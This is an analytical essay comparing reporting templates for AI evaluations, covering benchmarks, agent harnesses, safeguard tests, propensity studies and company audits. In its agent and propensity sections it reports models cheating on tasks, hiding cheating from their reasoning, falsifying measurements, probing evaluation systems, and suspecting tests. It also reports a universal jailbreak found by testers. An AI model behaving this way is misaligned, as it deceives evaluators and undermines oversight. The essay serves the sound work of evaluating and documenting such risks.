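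The database had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 model-benchmark pairs. Outsiders had supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and developers had supplied none. Some of this difference may come from how the data reached the database. The software converts results from common testing tools and collects them from leaderboards, so it could easily miss a temperature setting that a developer gave in a footnote.

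The median benchmark had only 10.7% of its fields filled in, but that figure probably depends more on how many benchmarks Auto-BenchmarkCards has described so far than on how well benchmark designers document their work. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a description from Auto-BenchmarkCards. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and the rest 11%.

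Independent confirmation is also rare, as 98.2% of the pairs had results from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than the threshold in 52% of them. GPT-5's score on MATH-500, for example, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% depending on who reported it.

The most dramatic example is less convincing. One organisation reported that Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and another reported 61.8%. But Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so these may be scores for different models. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their name-matching can make similar mistakes with benchmarks. Anyone can report an error through a form on the website, and the EvalEval Coalition keeps a record of corrections.

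Evaluation Cards can cover thousands of results because each one is a score on a named benchmark. These include many agent and safety tests. The format doesn't suit red-teaming reports that describe how testers got past a model's safeguards, because those reports aren't based on a benchmark. It suits human uplift studies and company audits just as badly. It also has little room for the evaluator's reasoning, which is what Audit Cards handles best.

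### A report structure for company audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside auditors to check the safety and security claims of leading AI developers, using confidential information. An audit could cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The paper focuses on the company, arguing that testing a model in isolation can lead to the wrong conclusion because risk also depends on the company's hardware and governance, and a model can do harm inside the company before its release.

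They propose a standard structure for the reports, which would cover:

- the scope of the audit
- the level of assurance
- the conclusions
- the reasoning behind them
- recommendations.

This structure can fit almost any evaluation, since even a benchmark report can have a scope and a conclusion. But the headings are so broad that auditors must decide nearly everything that goes under them. The authors partly intend this. They want auditors to follow a standardised process but choose their own methods, and to be able to change the scope if they find something unexpected. Brundage and colleagues also worry about audits becoming a box-ticking exercise.

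The most distinctive item is the level of assurance, which indicates how much confidence a reader can place in the findings. It has four grades, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier developers. At AAL-2, which the paper suggests as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's own statements and look at the company more broadly.

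AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered. A report at AAL-1 can't offer that assurance, and a label showing the level would make the difference obvious to a reader who skipped the methods section.

A single scale is useful because it doesn't depend on the method. A red-teamer and a governance auditor could both state how far they had relied on the company's word. But the scale combines several things, including access, trust in the company and the breadth of the audit. Evaluators with excellent access to one model but no view of the rest of the company might be hard to place on it. Two audits at the same level could also involve completely different tests.

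Brundage and colleagues also want evaluators to state the assumptions and conditions behind each finding. If a condition no longer holds, perhaps because the company has changed the model, the finding should automatically lapse. This goes further than the obsolescence item in Audit Cards, where auditors only have to name the changes that would make their findings obsolete. Somebody would have to monitor the company for those changes, so this probably wouldn't work for a small evaluator with two weeks of access.

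### Standards that cover one aspect of every evaluation

A template can also apply to all kinds of evaluation by covering only one aspect and leaving the rest to other documents. The AEF-1 standard, from a group of independent evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. It overlaps with the access and integrity features of Audit Cards. But an evaluator with poor access can still complete an audit card honestly, while a minimum standard gives it grounds to ask the developer for better terms.

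PREP-Eval, a 2025 protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, covers planning. Evaluators register a plan before they run the test and record any departures from it in the report. They can still change their methods, but readers can see what changed. None of the three developers in the STREAM review met the criterion of stating what results would have changed their conclusions. Under PREP-Eval, an evaluator could state those results in the plan and would then have to report any later change to them.

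Public records of evaluations rarely include registered plans so far. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to one, but Ghosh and colleagues found it empty for every benchmark. They hope to connect their records to PREP-Eval and to audit cards once both have working systems, which would supply some of the decisions their software can't extract. Registered plans suit fixed benchmarks, where evaluators can specify nearly everything in advance, better than red-teaming, where they often decide what to try next after seeing how the model responds.

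*Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers misrepresent AI capabilities, includes a checklist called VERSIO-AI that deals mainly with elicitation. Its designers would ideally like others to build it into the reporting framework for each type of evaluation. It would be a separate document only for evaluations without their own framework. Evaluators whose framework included the checklist would complete one form instead of two, but the owners of many frameworks would have to agree to adopt it.

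According to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a project called Evals-Consensus published its first guidance on general evaluation practices that month. It followed a public consultation and a Delphi process, in which experts give their opinions over several rounds to work towards consensus. The guidance recommends that evaluators adopt shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. People and organisations from several sectors signed a statement in support.

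### Items that the formats share

The three broadest proposals have more in common than their different designs suggest. The table shows what each one has on nine subjects.

| Subject | Audit Cards | Evaluation Cards | Frontier AI Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Goals, threats and intended use | What the benchmark measures and its intended use | Part of the audit's scope |
| What the evaluators tested | System version, parts and tools | Standardised model name and details | Systems and company practices |
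| Basis for the findings | Method, justifications and guidance on scores | Scores, scoring rules and settings | Conclusions and reasoning |
| Limits | Assumptions and limitations | Known limitations and missing information | Assumptions and level of assurance |
| Relationship with the developer | Selection, payment, conflicts and contract terms | Developer, outsider or joint work | Disclosure of financial relationships |
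| Access | Type of access, time and resources | None | Reflected in the level of assurance |
| Expiry | Changes that would make findings obsolete | Whether the model or benchmark is still maintained | Conditions for the findings to remain valid |
| Plain summary | Executive summary | Summary view | Versions for different readers |
| Corrections | Contact details and feedback channels | Public form | A chance for the company to correct factual errors |

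Access is the only item entirely missing from one of the formats, Evaluation Cards, because the public databases behind them rarely include it. The Canadian institute's minimum list for every evaluator includes many of the same items. ISED adds that a statement of purpose helps readers judge whether the evaluator's other choices were appropriate, which applies to uplift studies as well as benchmarks.

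This agreement is encouraging, but the proposals aren't independent. Anka Reuel is an author of all three, Stephen Casper is an author of two, and Ghosh and colleagues cite Audit Cards. The same list from evaluators with no connection to this group would be stronger evidence.

The formats also agree much more on which subjects to cover than on what to write about them. Evaluation Cards reduces the evaluator's relationship with the developer to one of three labels, which software can sort across thousands of results. An audit card might have a paragraph on who chose the evaluator, who paid, and what the contract prevented the evaluator from publishing. If a developer hires a testing firm and can veto its report, the firm's results could still get the same "third-party" label in Evaluation Cards as those of a university group with no ties to the developer.

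## What a shared template can make comparable

The usual argument for a standard template has three premises:

- Readers need to compare the results of different evaluations.
- They can't, because evaluators report their results in different ways.
- A shared template would fix this.

Many readers need comparisons. A buyer has to choose between models, and an official may want to know whether this year's model is more dangerous than last year's. But a developer that has just learned how a tester got past its safeguards can fix the problem without comparing anything. Some comparisons rank models against each other, while others check one model against a fixed threshold, and a test can be much better for ranking than for checking thresholds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every agent benchmark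 it checked.

A shared template only partly makes evaluation results comparable. Two evaluators who fill in the same form may have run different tests, or identical tests that were too small to tell the models apart. Better reporting helps readers notice these problems but doesn't remove them.

### Items, meanings and conditions

Whether a template would fix the problem depends on what has to match between reports. A template has the most control over whether two reports contain the same items, less over whether the evaluators mean the same thing by them, and the least over whether they ran their tests in the same way.

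| What matches | Example | What a template can do |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Both reports give a success rate | Require the item |
| Meanings | Both define it as the share of tasks solved on a single attempt | Define the item |
| Test conditions | Both evaluators gave the model the same prompts, tools and computing budget | Record the conditions, so that readers can see any differences |

If a template requires a success rate but doesn't define it, almost any number will meet the requirement. A definition is much more useful, although people can still apply it differently. Even STREAM's own scoring of reports against its criteria required some subjective judgement. A template can't give a small evaluator more computing power or make it switch to another firm's software. But if the completed template shows that two tests differed, readers can at least avoid a bad comparison.

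### 83 versus 87

Suppose two evaluators report the scores from ISED's example, 83 and 87 out of 100, for two models, and each evaluator drew its questions at random from the same large pool. The 95% intervals overlap, at about 74% to 89% for the lower score and 79% to 92% for the higher one.

To compare the models, readers need the uncertainty in the gap between them. A score has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. Variances add up when the tests are independent, so the standard error of the difference is

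√(0.83 × 0.17/100 + 0.87 × 0.13/100) ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 points. The observed gap of 4 points is smaller than that. A 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −6 to +14 points, so the model with 87 might be a lot better or slightly worse. With the same percentages, each evaluator would have needed about 600 questions before the gap became statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

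Readers who dismiss every difference between models whose intervals overlap will miss some real ones. Two intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores exceeds the sum of their margins of error. That requirement is stricter than necessary, because it's unlikely that one model was very lucky and the other very unlucky. If one model scored 83 and another 93, their intervals would be about 74% to 89% and 86% to 97%. These overlap, yet the gap is about 2.2 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much only about 3% of the time.

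A template can support this calculation by including the number of questions and the number of correct answers. Results for each question would help further if both evaluators used the same 100 questions. Suppose the better model correctly answered every question the other did, plus four more. The standard error of the difference would then fall from 5 points to about 2, because the difficulty of the questions affects both models alike.

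### One model, three success rates

The number of attempts per task, and how they are scored, can affect a reported result even more than sample size. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any single attempt. Over ten independent attempts, it has about a 97% chance of solving a task at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰), a measure called pass@10. A stricter evaluator might count a task as solved only if at least six of 11 attempts succeed, and would report about 8%. A field called "success rate" could therefore contain 8%, 30% or 97% for the same model.

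All three figures can be useful. A customer who asks a chatbot about refunds usually asks once, but an attacker may ask the same question in hundreds of ways and needs only one useful answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to document the metric and how they combined the attempts, because the method of combining them affects what the test measures.

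Readers also can't reliably convert one figure into another. The 97% assumes that every task is equally hard for the model. If the model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, ten attempts still give 30%. If it has a 60% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the other half, ten attempts give about 50%. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) estimates how success varies across tasks, and its estimates from five trials per task closely tracked results from 80 trials. A template that asked for the successes and attempts on each task, rather than only the average, would let readers make such estimates.

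### Two kinds of accuracy

A report can state the number of attempts and still leave unclear what it means by "accuracy". *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the specific questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on similar questions in general. The interval around the score of 83 is for generalized accuracy. If the model gives the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy on those 100 questions is exactly 83%, with no margin of error.

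Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, shows that on GPQA-Diamond the estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy were similar, but the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they allow for the choice of questions. Some pairs of models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so two evaluators could analyse the same answers correctly and disagree about whether one model is better.

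The standard formula for the margin of error divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. The result is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for accuracy on the fixed benchmark. A template with a "margin of error" field needs to have evaluators state which accuracy the margin refers to and how they calculated it.

A shared template probably shouldn't prescribe the calculation. Keller and colleagues demonstrate a generalized linear mixed model, which can estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of models from the same data. It gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but relies on more assumptions. NIST asks evaluators to define the measure explicitly but lets them choose the method.

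An average can also hide differences that a more detailed analysis would show. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and the other on whether arguments were logically valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent when they repeated the same question, but their performance varied more between questions than it did on the logic task.

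### What evaluators should hold constant

The Network advises evaluators always to keep scoring comparable by using the same criteria, rubrics and graders. Otherwise a difference in scores may reflect the graders rather than the models. Whether to hold prompts and settings constant depends on the evaluator's aim. An evaluator should hold them constant to test whether a particular prompt works better for one model than another. But if the aim is to find out what each model can do, a shared prompt that happens to suit only one of them would make the comparison unfair.

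The strict rule for scoring is easy to follow within one study but much harder across organisations. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report an example in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a revised set of software engineering tasks. The old scoring software couldn't apply its hidden tests if an agent had edited certain files, even when the edit was part of a correct solution. Two models lost 44 runs as a result. The repaired software could score those edits, so identical code could fail under one version and pass under the other. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, so a template should ask for the version of the benchmark and its scoring software as well as the benchmark's name.

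The more permissive advice on prompts makes disclosure more important, because two evaluators can legitimately use different settings. The Network asks evaluators to report the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers, alongside the results. But the labels for this setting aren't standardised either. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) requested "high" effort throughout and warned that the label may not mean the same amount of thinking in different software. Two reports that both list "high" effort could therefore describe different tests.

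### How much the harness matters

An AI agent works through a harness, which some researchers call a scaffold. This is the software that gives the model its tools, controls what stays in its memory and handles errors. Li and colleagues tested the same models in several harnesses on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. In the OpenHands harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In the PI harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38.

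Claude's lead of five tasks in OpenHands could easily be chance. The 38-percentage-point change in the gap between harnesses is less likely to be, since it is roughly three standard errors. Some of the causes were mundane. For example, PI's command line has no default time limit, so 34 runs across two of the study's benchmarks got stuck on a final command that never finished. OpenHands stopped 55 runs because the agent kept repeating the same failed action.

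*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) argues that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks, at least among leading models. It cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the original SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. Six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in the standard harness. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the paper's argument, because models chosen for being the best tend to have similar scores.

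Other studies found much smaller effects:

- Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. Changing the harness moved the models' scores by 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, but the choice of model explained only 2.7%.
- *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models on AI research and development tasks. Their order was the same in all three harness settings, and no model's best score out of three runs moved by more than 0.035 on average.
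- *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different harnesses, but only 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The newer group covers fewer harnesses and mixes two models, so the narrowing isn't certain.

Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. Most models in the coding study solved over 95% of the tasks in most harnesses, which left little room for a harness to help or harm them. On Terminal-Bench 4, even the best combination solved only about 60%.

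Chance also explains some of the reported effects. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o completed four fewer of 15 tasks when the harness strategy changed. But when the researchers repeated one test of another model without changing anything, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. If a template records the harness but not the number of runs, readers could attribute a chance difference to the harness.

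Hardy and colleagues measure the reliability of a ranking on a scale from 0 to 1. They take the variance that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked, and calculate it as a share of that variance plus the noise. For combinations of model and harness, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 on nine benchmarks. For the underlying models, it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. The figures for models are quite uncertain because most of the benchmarks had results from only two harnesses.

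Adding more tasks wouldn't make the model ranking much more reliable. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the ranking's reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. An evaluator would have to test the models in more harnesses instead. A small evaluator may not be able to afford this, but it can still state whether its result is about a model or a particular combination of model and harness. That statement would be a good item for any agent template.

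### Budgets and other settings

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (pieces of text) a model can process on each task, and this limit can affect the result. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates each model's 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the cybersecurity tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

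*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of larger compute budgets varies greatly between benchmarks. Budgets much larger than typical published ones added about 12 points on average on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and about as much on FrontierMath, although the FrontierMath estimate rests on only 12 problems. The gain was just 0.3 points on both HealthBench, a medical test, and SWE-Bench Pro. Counting the best of several answers to each task added between 6 and 17 points, depending on the benchmark.

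A fixed token budget allows a fair comparison at that budget but understates how fast the best models are improving. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI limited the budget to 2.5 million tokens so that its results would be comparable. Newer models gain more from larger budgets, and the fitted trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens.

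McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets, which needn't require a separate test for each one. They record how many tokens a model had used when it first reached its best answer, which shows what it would have scored under any lower limit. A template could include a field for that number on each task, although the longest runs would still be expensive.

Smaller settings also matter. Dan and colleagues describe a model that had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Prompts can also change results, but many studies change them together with other things. Zhang and colleagues cite a case where changes to the prompt, the surrounding software and the checks on the model's work raised a score from 52.8% to 66.5%. Nobody can tell from those two scores how much the prompt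 contributed.

### False comparability

A shared template could make comparisons less reliable, because readers who see the same layout and the same box for a score in every report may assume that the scores measure the same thing. Accountants have a similar concern. The Conceptual Framework of IFRS, the organisation behind international accounting standards, says that "Comparability is not uniformity" and that making unlike things look alike doesn't help people compare them.

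This is a good objection to a template with a large box for the score and an optional appendix for everything else, but a much weaker one to a template that keeps the score and its conditions together. Readers can easily compare a bare "87%" with any other percentage. If the score is reported as "87% of 100 questions, one attempt each, in OpenHands, with no internet access", they know what to check before comparing it with something else. People also compare scores without a template, as agent leaderboards show, so avoiding a common form doesn't prevent misleading comparisons.

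Zhang and colleagues take a similar view. They accept both using a single standard harness and deliberately varying the harness as valid ways to compare models, but they ask evaluators to disclose the harness in every evaluation rather than all use the same one. A template can require that disclosure without telling evaluators which harness to use. It could also include a "not recorded" value, so that readers don't mistake a missing setting for a default one. Software could then flag mismatches, as the comparability signal in Evaluation Cards does.

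The objection still partly holds, because a template reveals only differences in the settings it covers, and few designers would have thought to include the time limit on PI's command line. Naming the exact version of the harness lets other evaluators look up such details later, and transcripts can show problems that nobody anticipated. Even then, readers may learn only that two scores aren't comparable. No formula converts Claude's result in PI into the result it would have had in OpenHands, so someone who needs that comparison has to run the test again.

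## What different kinds of evaluation need to report

Test conditions such as the harness and token budget apply only to some kinds of evaluation. An audit of a company's safety procedures has neither, and a team that spends two weeks looking for a way past one safeguard may have no success rate worth quoting. These differences are the main argument against a single template. A template limited to items that suit every evaluation would require too little for readers to interpret any particular result, while one that included everything that matters for some kind of evaluation would give most evaluators fields that make no sense for their work.

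The recommendations that Ghosh and colleagues collected from the literature show that evaluators' needs differ widely. One is to report the standard deviation along with the average score, but a company auditor usually has no average score. Another is to let auditors question a company's staff about training, but someone running a public benchmark has nobody to interview.

If a template field is meaningless for a particular evaluation, the evaluator can leave it blank, and readers will see that it's blank. A field does more harm if the evaluator can fill it with a number that looks comparable to those in other reports but means something different.

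| Kind of evaluation | What readers need besides the result |
|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | Number, format and source of the questions; the grader; scores to compare with |
| Agent evaluation | Tools, harness and budget; checks of the transcripts for cheating, and their effect on the score |
| Safeguard test | The testers' skill and time; the safeguards in place; what counted as success; when the testers stopped |
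| Propensity evaluation | The scenarios and how realistic they were; the model's instructions; signs that it recognised a test |
| Human uplift study | The participants; what the control group could use; the time limit; the measure of success |
| Company-level audit | The documents, data and staff available to the auditors; what the company refused or withdrew |

### Benchmarks

A benchmark score depends on the questions and the grading. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (from before February 2025) describes how the institute calibrated its automated graders against human experts' scores. Without such a check, a high score might only reflect a lenient grader.

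Reports that include human comparison scores also need to say who was tested and under what conditions. Experts who scored 60% with ten minutes per question and no internet are a much weaker comparison than experts who had a whole day and a reason to try hard. The AI Security Institute lists internet access, time, incentives and expertise among the choices evaluators face when recruiting people for these comparisons.

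All these items depend on the test having a fixed list of questions with right answers. The institute advised against making strong claims from automated tests alone, because they don't mirror real use. It planned to run them as a quick screen, followed by expert red-teaming and uplift studies if the results were surprising or worrying. A template that fits only benchmarks would therefore leave out the tests behind the more important conclusions.

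### Agent evaluations

An agent's score can be unreadable even with the harness and budget on record, if nobody checked how the agent got it. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon on software tasks, at a 50% success rate. But the model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

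| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, so a form with one box for the score would have shown 11.3 hours. The other two estimates lie outside that score's interval of 5 to 40 hours, so the interval doesn't cover the full uncertainty. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. A benchmark form has no place for that reasoning, or for the list of what OpenAI gave the evaluators, such as the model's raw reasoning and written answers to a questionnaire about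 risk.

Reports on agents therefore need to explain how the evaluators looked for cheating. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that two simple checks, asking the model and reading its written reasoning, don't work well. Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, but their written reasoning often didn't mention it, and when asked afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The institute uses an automated monitor, treats its counts as minimums, and reviews transcripts by hand for the capability results it publishes.

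One of its tasks was accidentally impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. A score sheet would have recorded the incident only as a failed task.

### Safeguard tests

A safeguard test is a search for weaknesses, and readers can't interpret its result without knowing who searched and for how long. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. Experts at UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past the safeguards on many requests. It worked across the malicious requests OpenAI provided, including in longer exchanges where the model acted as an agent. The testers also built custom software to strengthen the attack.

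A benchmark form could hold a success rate for those requests, but it has no field for the custom software or the testers' expertise. OpenAI's account also omits how long the testers needed, which matters because an attack that takes a specialist one afternoon is a very different finding from one that takes a team three months.

The time testers spend matters even more if they find nothing. Suppose testers of a certain skill would take 27 hours on average to get past a safeguard, and their chance of success is the same in every hour. The chance that they find nothing in T hours is then e^(−T/27), which is about 5% for 80 hours. Finding nothing in 80 hours is therefore fairly good evidence that similar testers would need more than 27 hours on average. It is weak evidence of what they could do in 1,000 hours, and even weaker evidence of what better testers could do. The chance of success also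 may not be constant, because people learn as they go.

The stopping rule also affects how many successful attacks are reported. Testers who stop at their first success will always report one, however many others exist. A team that reports five may have attacked a stronger system and kept going after the first success.

Evaluators also need to state which protections they tested. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), one set of jailbreak tests targets the model directly, without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect it in use, so the results cover only one layer of the defences. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A template with a field for "hours of testing" could place that figure next to another evaluator's 80 hours of human work, although the two measure different things.

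### Propensity evaluations

A propensity evaluation puts a model in an invented situation and records what it does, so the report needs to describe the situation in detail as well as the model's behaviour. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the model sometimes submitted falsified measurements to auditors to avoid regulatory violations. The goals in its system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) significantly influenced how deceptively it behaved. If a report gave only the rate of deception, readers couldn't tell how strongly the evaluators had pushed the model towards its goal.

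The model may also realise it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists an early 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for which Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the explanation from Anthropic's system card. Apollo got access to two early versions of the model, one on 24 January and the other on 26 January. It found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often said that it thought it was being evaluated. Apollo didn't believe it could learn much more about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

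On a benchmark form, this would probably have appeared as zero cases of serious misalignment, which readers would have taken as good news. The evaluators needed a way to report that they could not answer the question with this test.

Even a measure of test awareness needs careful explanation. OpenAI describes how Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples Apollo found at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned such suspicions less often. Apollo warned, in remarks quoted by Forkast, that the model might be less aware of being tested or might only be showing it less.

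There is less agreement on how to run these tests than on how to run benchmarks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A template can reasonably require evaluators to report signs that a model is aware it is being tested, but prescribing one way to measure them would be harder to justify.

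### Human uplift studies

An uplift study measures a difference between two groups of people, so readers need to know who the participants were, how the evaluators divided them, and what the control group could use instead of the AI system. The same model will seem much more helpful if the control group has only a textbook than if it can search the internet. The measured benefit will also depend on whether the participants already know the subject.

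A benchmark's "number of items" field could cause a serious mistake here. Suppose a study has 20 people in each group, and each person attempts ten short tasks. The group with AI completes 60% of its tasks and the control group 40%. An evaluator who entered 400 results and applied the usual benchmark formula would get a 95% interval of about 10 to 30 percentage points for the difference, which looks like clear evidence that the AI helped.

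But the ten results from one person aren't independent, because a skilled participant tends to do well on all of them. In the extreme case, where each person completes either every task or none, the study has only 40 independent results. The interval then runs from about −10 to +50 points, so the AI might not have helped at all. The right interval lies in between, and readers can't judge where unless the report gives the number of people as well as the number of tasks.

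### Company-level audits

An auditor's conclusions about a company depend on what the company let the auditor see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

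This audit did produce a number that would fit on a benchmark form. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's internal version of a benchmark index had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were nearer 1.3 or 3. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That guess depends on the auditors' judgment and access, so readers could not use a confidence interval to decide how far to trust it.

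Some of the most useful information in the report concerned the audit itself:

- Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. A form that covers only completed work would hide this.
- One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.
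- METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions.

Other company-level work produces no measurements. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Its criticisms included the sample size, framing and level of detail in the questions of a staff survey. Such a review judges an argument, so a useful report has to set out the company's case and explain where it fails. In an earlier review of a pilot risk report, METR separated the non-public evidence into existing internal documents, written answers and interviews. This helps readers because a document that predates the review is probably harder to tailor to the auditors than an answer in an interview.

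### Evaluations that combine several kinds

Reports don't always fit into one row of the table. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It relied mainly on the model's performance on an AI research task, together with information from a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. A reader needs the agent items for the task and some of the audit items for the questionnaire and interview, even though all of this evidence supports the same conclusion.

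Templates with separate modules would therefore have to let evaluators use more than one. They would also need a place for evaluators to state what they left out. In its September summary on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) named two claims it was trying to assess, both about whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic. It had tested the model on five tasks over ten business days. It added that it had not assessed the model's alignment or checked whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Without that statement, readers could easily mistake a report on research ability for a general safety check.

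### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI published its playbook in May 2026 to share lessons about third-party evaluation and influence emerging standards. OpenAI argues that evaluators should start with the claim they want to support, because that determines which setup is right, and it distinguishes three kinds of claim.

To measure what a model can do, an evaluator should use the strongest credible harness, tools and budget. To claim that one system is better than another, the evaluator should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either a shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. To claim that safeguards are strong enough, the evaluator should test them against the strongest credible attack from the kind of attacker the claim covers.

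For advanced AI agents, the playbook recommends six disclosures:

- The claim: a comparison, an estimate of the most a system can do, or a test of safeguards.
- The content of the evaluation, in enough detail to show which skills or failures it covers.
- The system tested, including its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards.
- The budget, such as attempts, tokens, time and cost.
- The methods of elicitation, and how closely the test matches the broader claim.
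- Checks on whether the result is valid, and how any problems affected the score.

The budget item includes the expected cost per success, which can change how readers interpret a low score. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $5, the attacker can expect to pay about $250 for a success. OpenAI also wants evaluators to describe a result as a lower bound if performance was still improving at the largest feasible budget.

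The validity checks cover cheating, refusals, test questions that leaked into the training data, faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance. In an example OpenAI gives, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, then at about 6 after human reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating. An evaluator who disclosed only the harness and the budget could have reported either number.

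These items work well for agents, and most also work for safeguard tests. But the playbook explicitly leaves open how outsiders should evaluate propensities, and it has no items for the participants in an uplift study or the interviews in an audit.

OpenAI is also one of the companies these evaluators test. Some of its advice works against its obvious interests, since stronger elicitation tends to make a model look more dangerous. Other advice suits it better, such as asking evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, and warning that safeguard tests with too large a budget could exaggerate a problem. Both points are defensible, but an evaluator might reasonably want to make those decisions without the developer.

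More importantly, the playbook, like STREAM, has no item on payment, refused access or the developer's power to block publication. METR opened its report on GPT-5.6 Sol by disclosing that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR said their review had not changed its conclusions, but advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An evaluator could make all six disclosures OpenAI lists without mentioning any of this.

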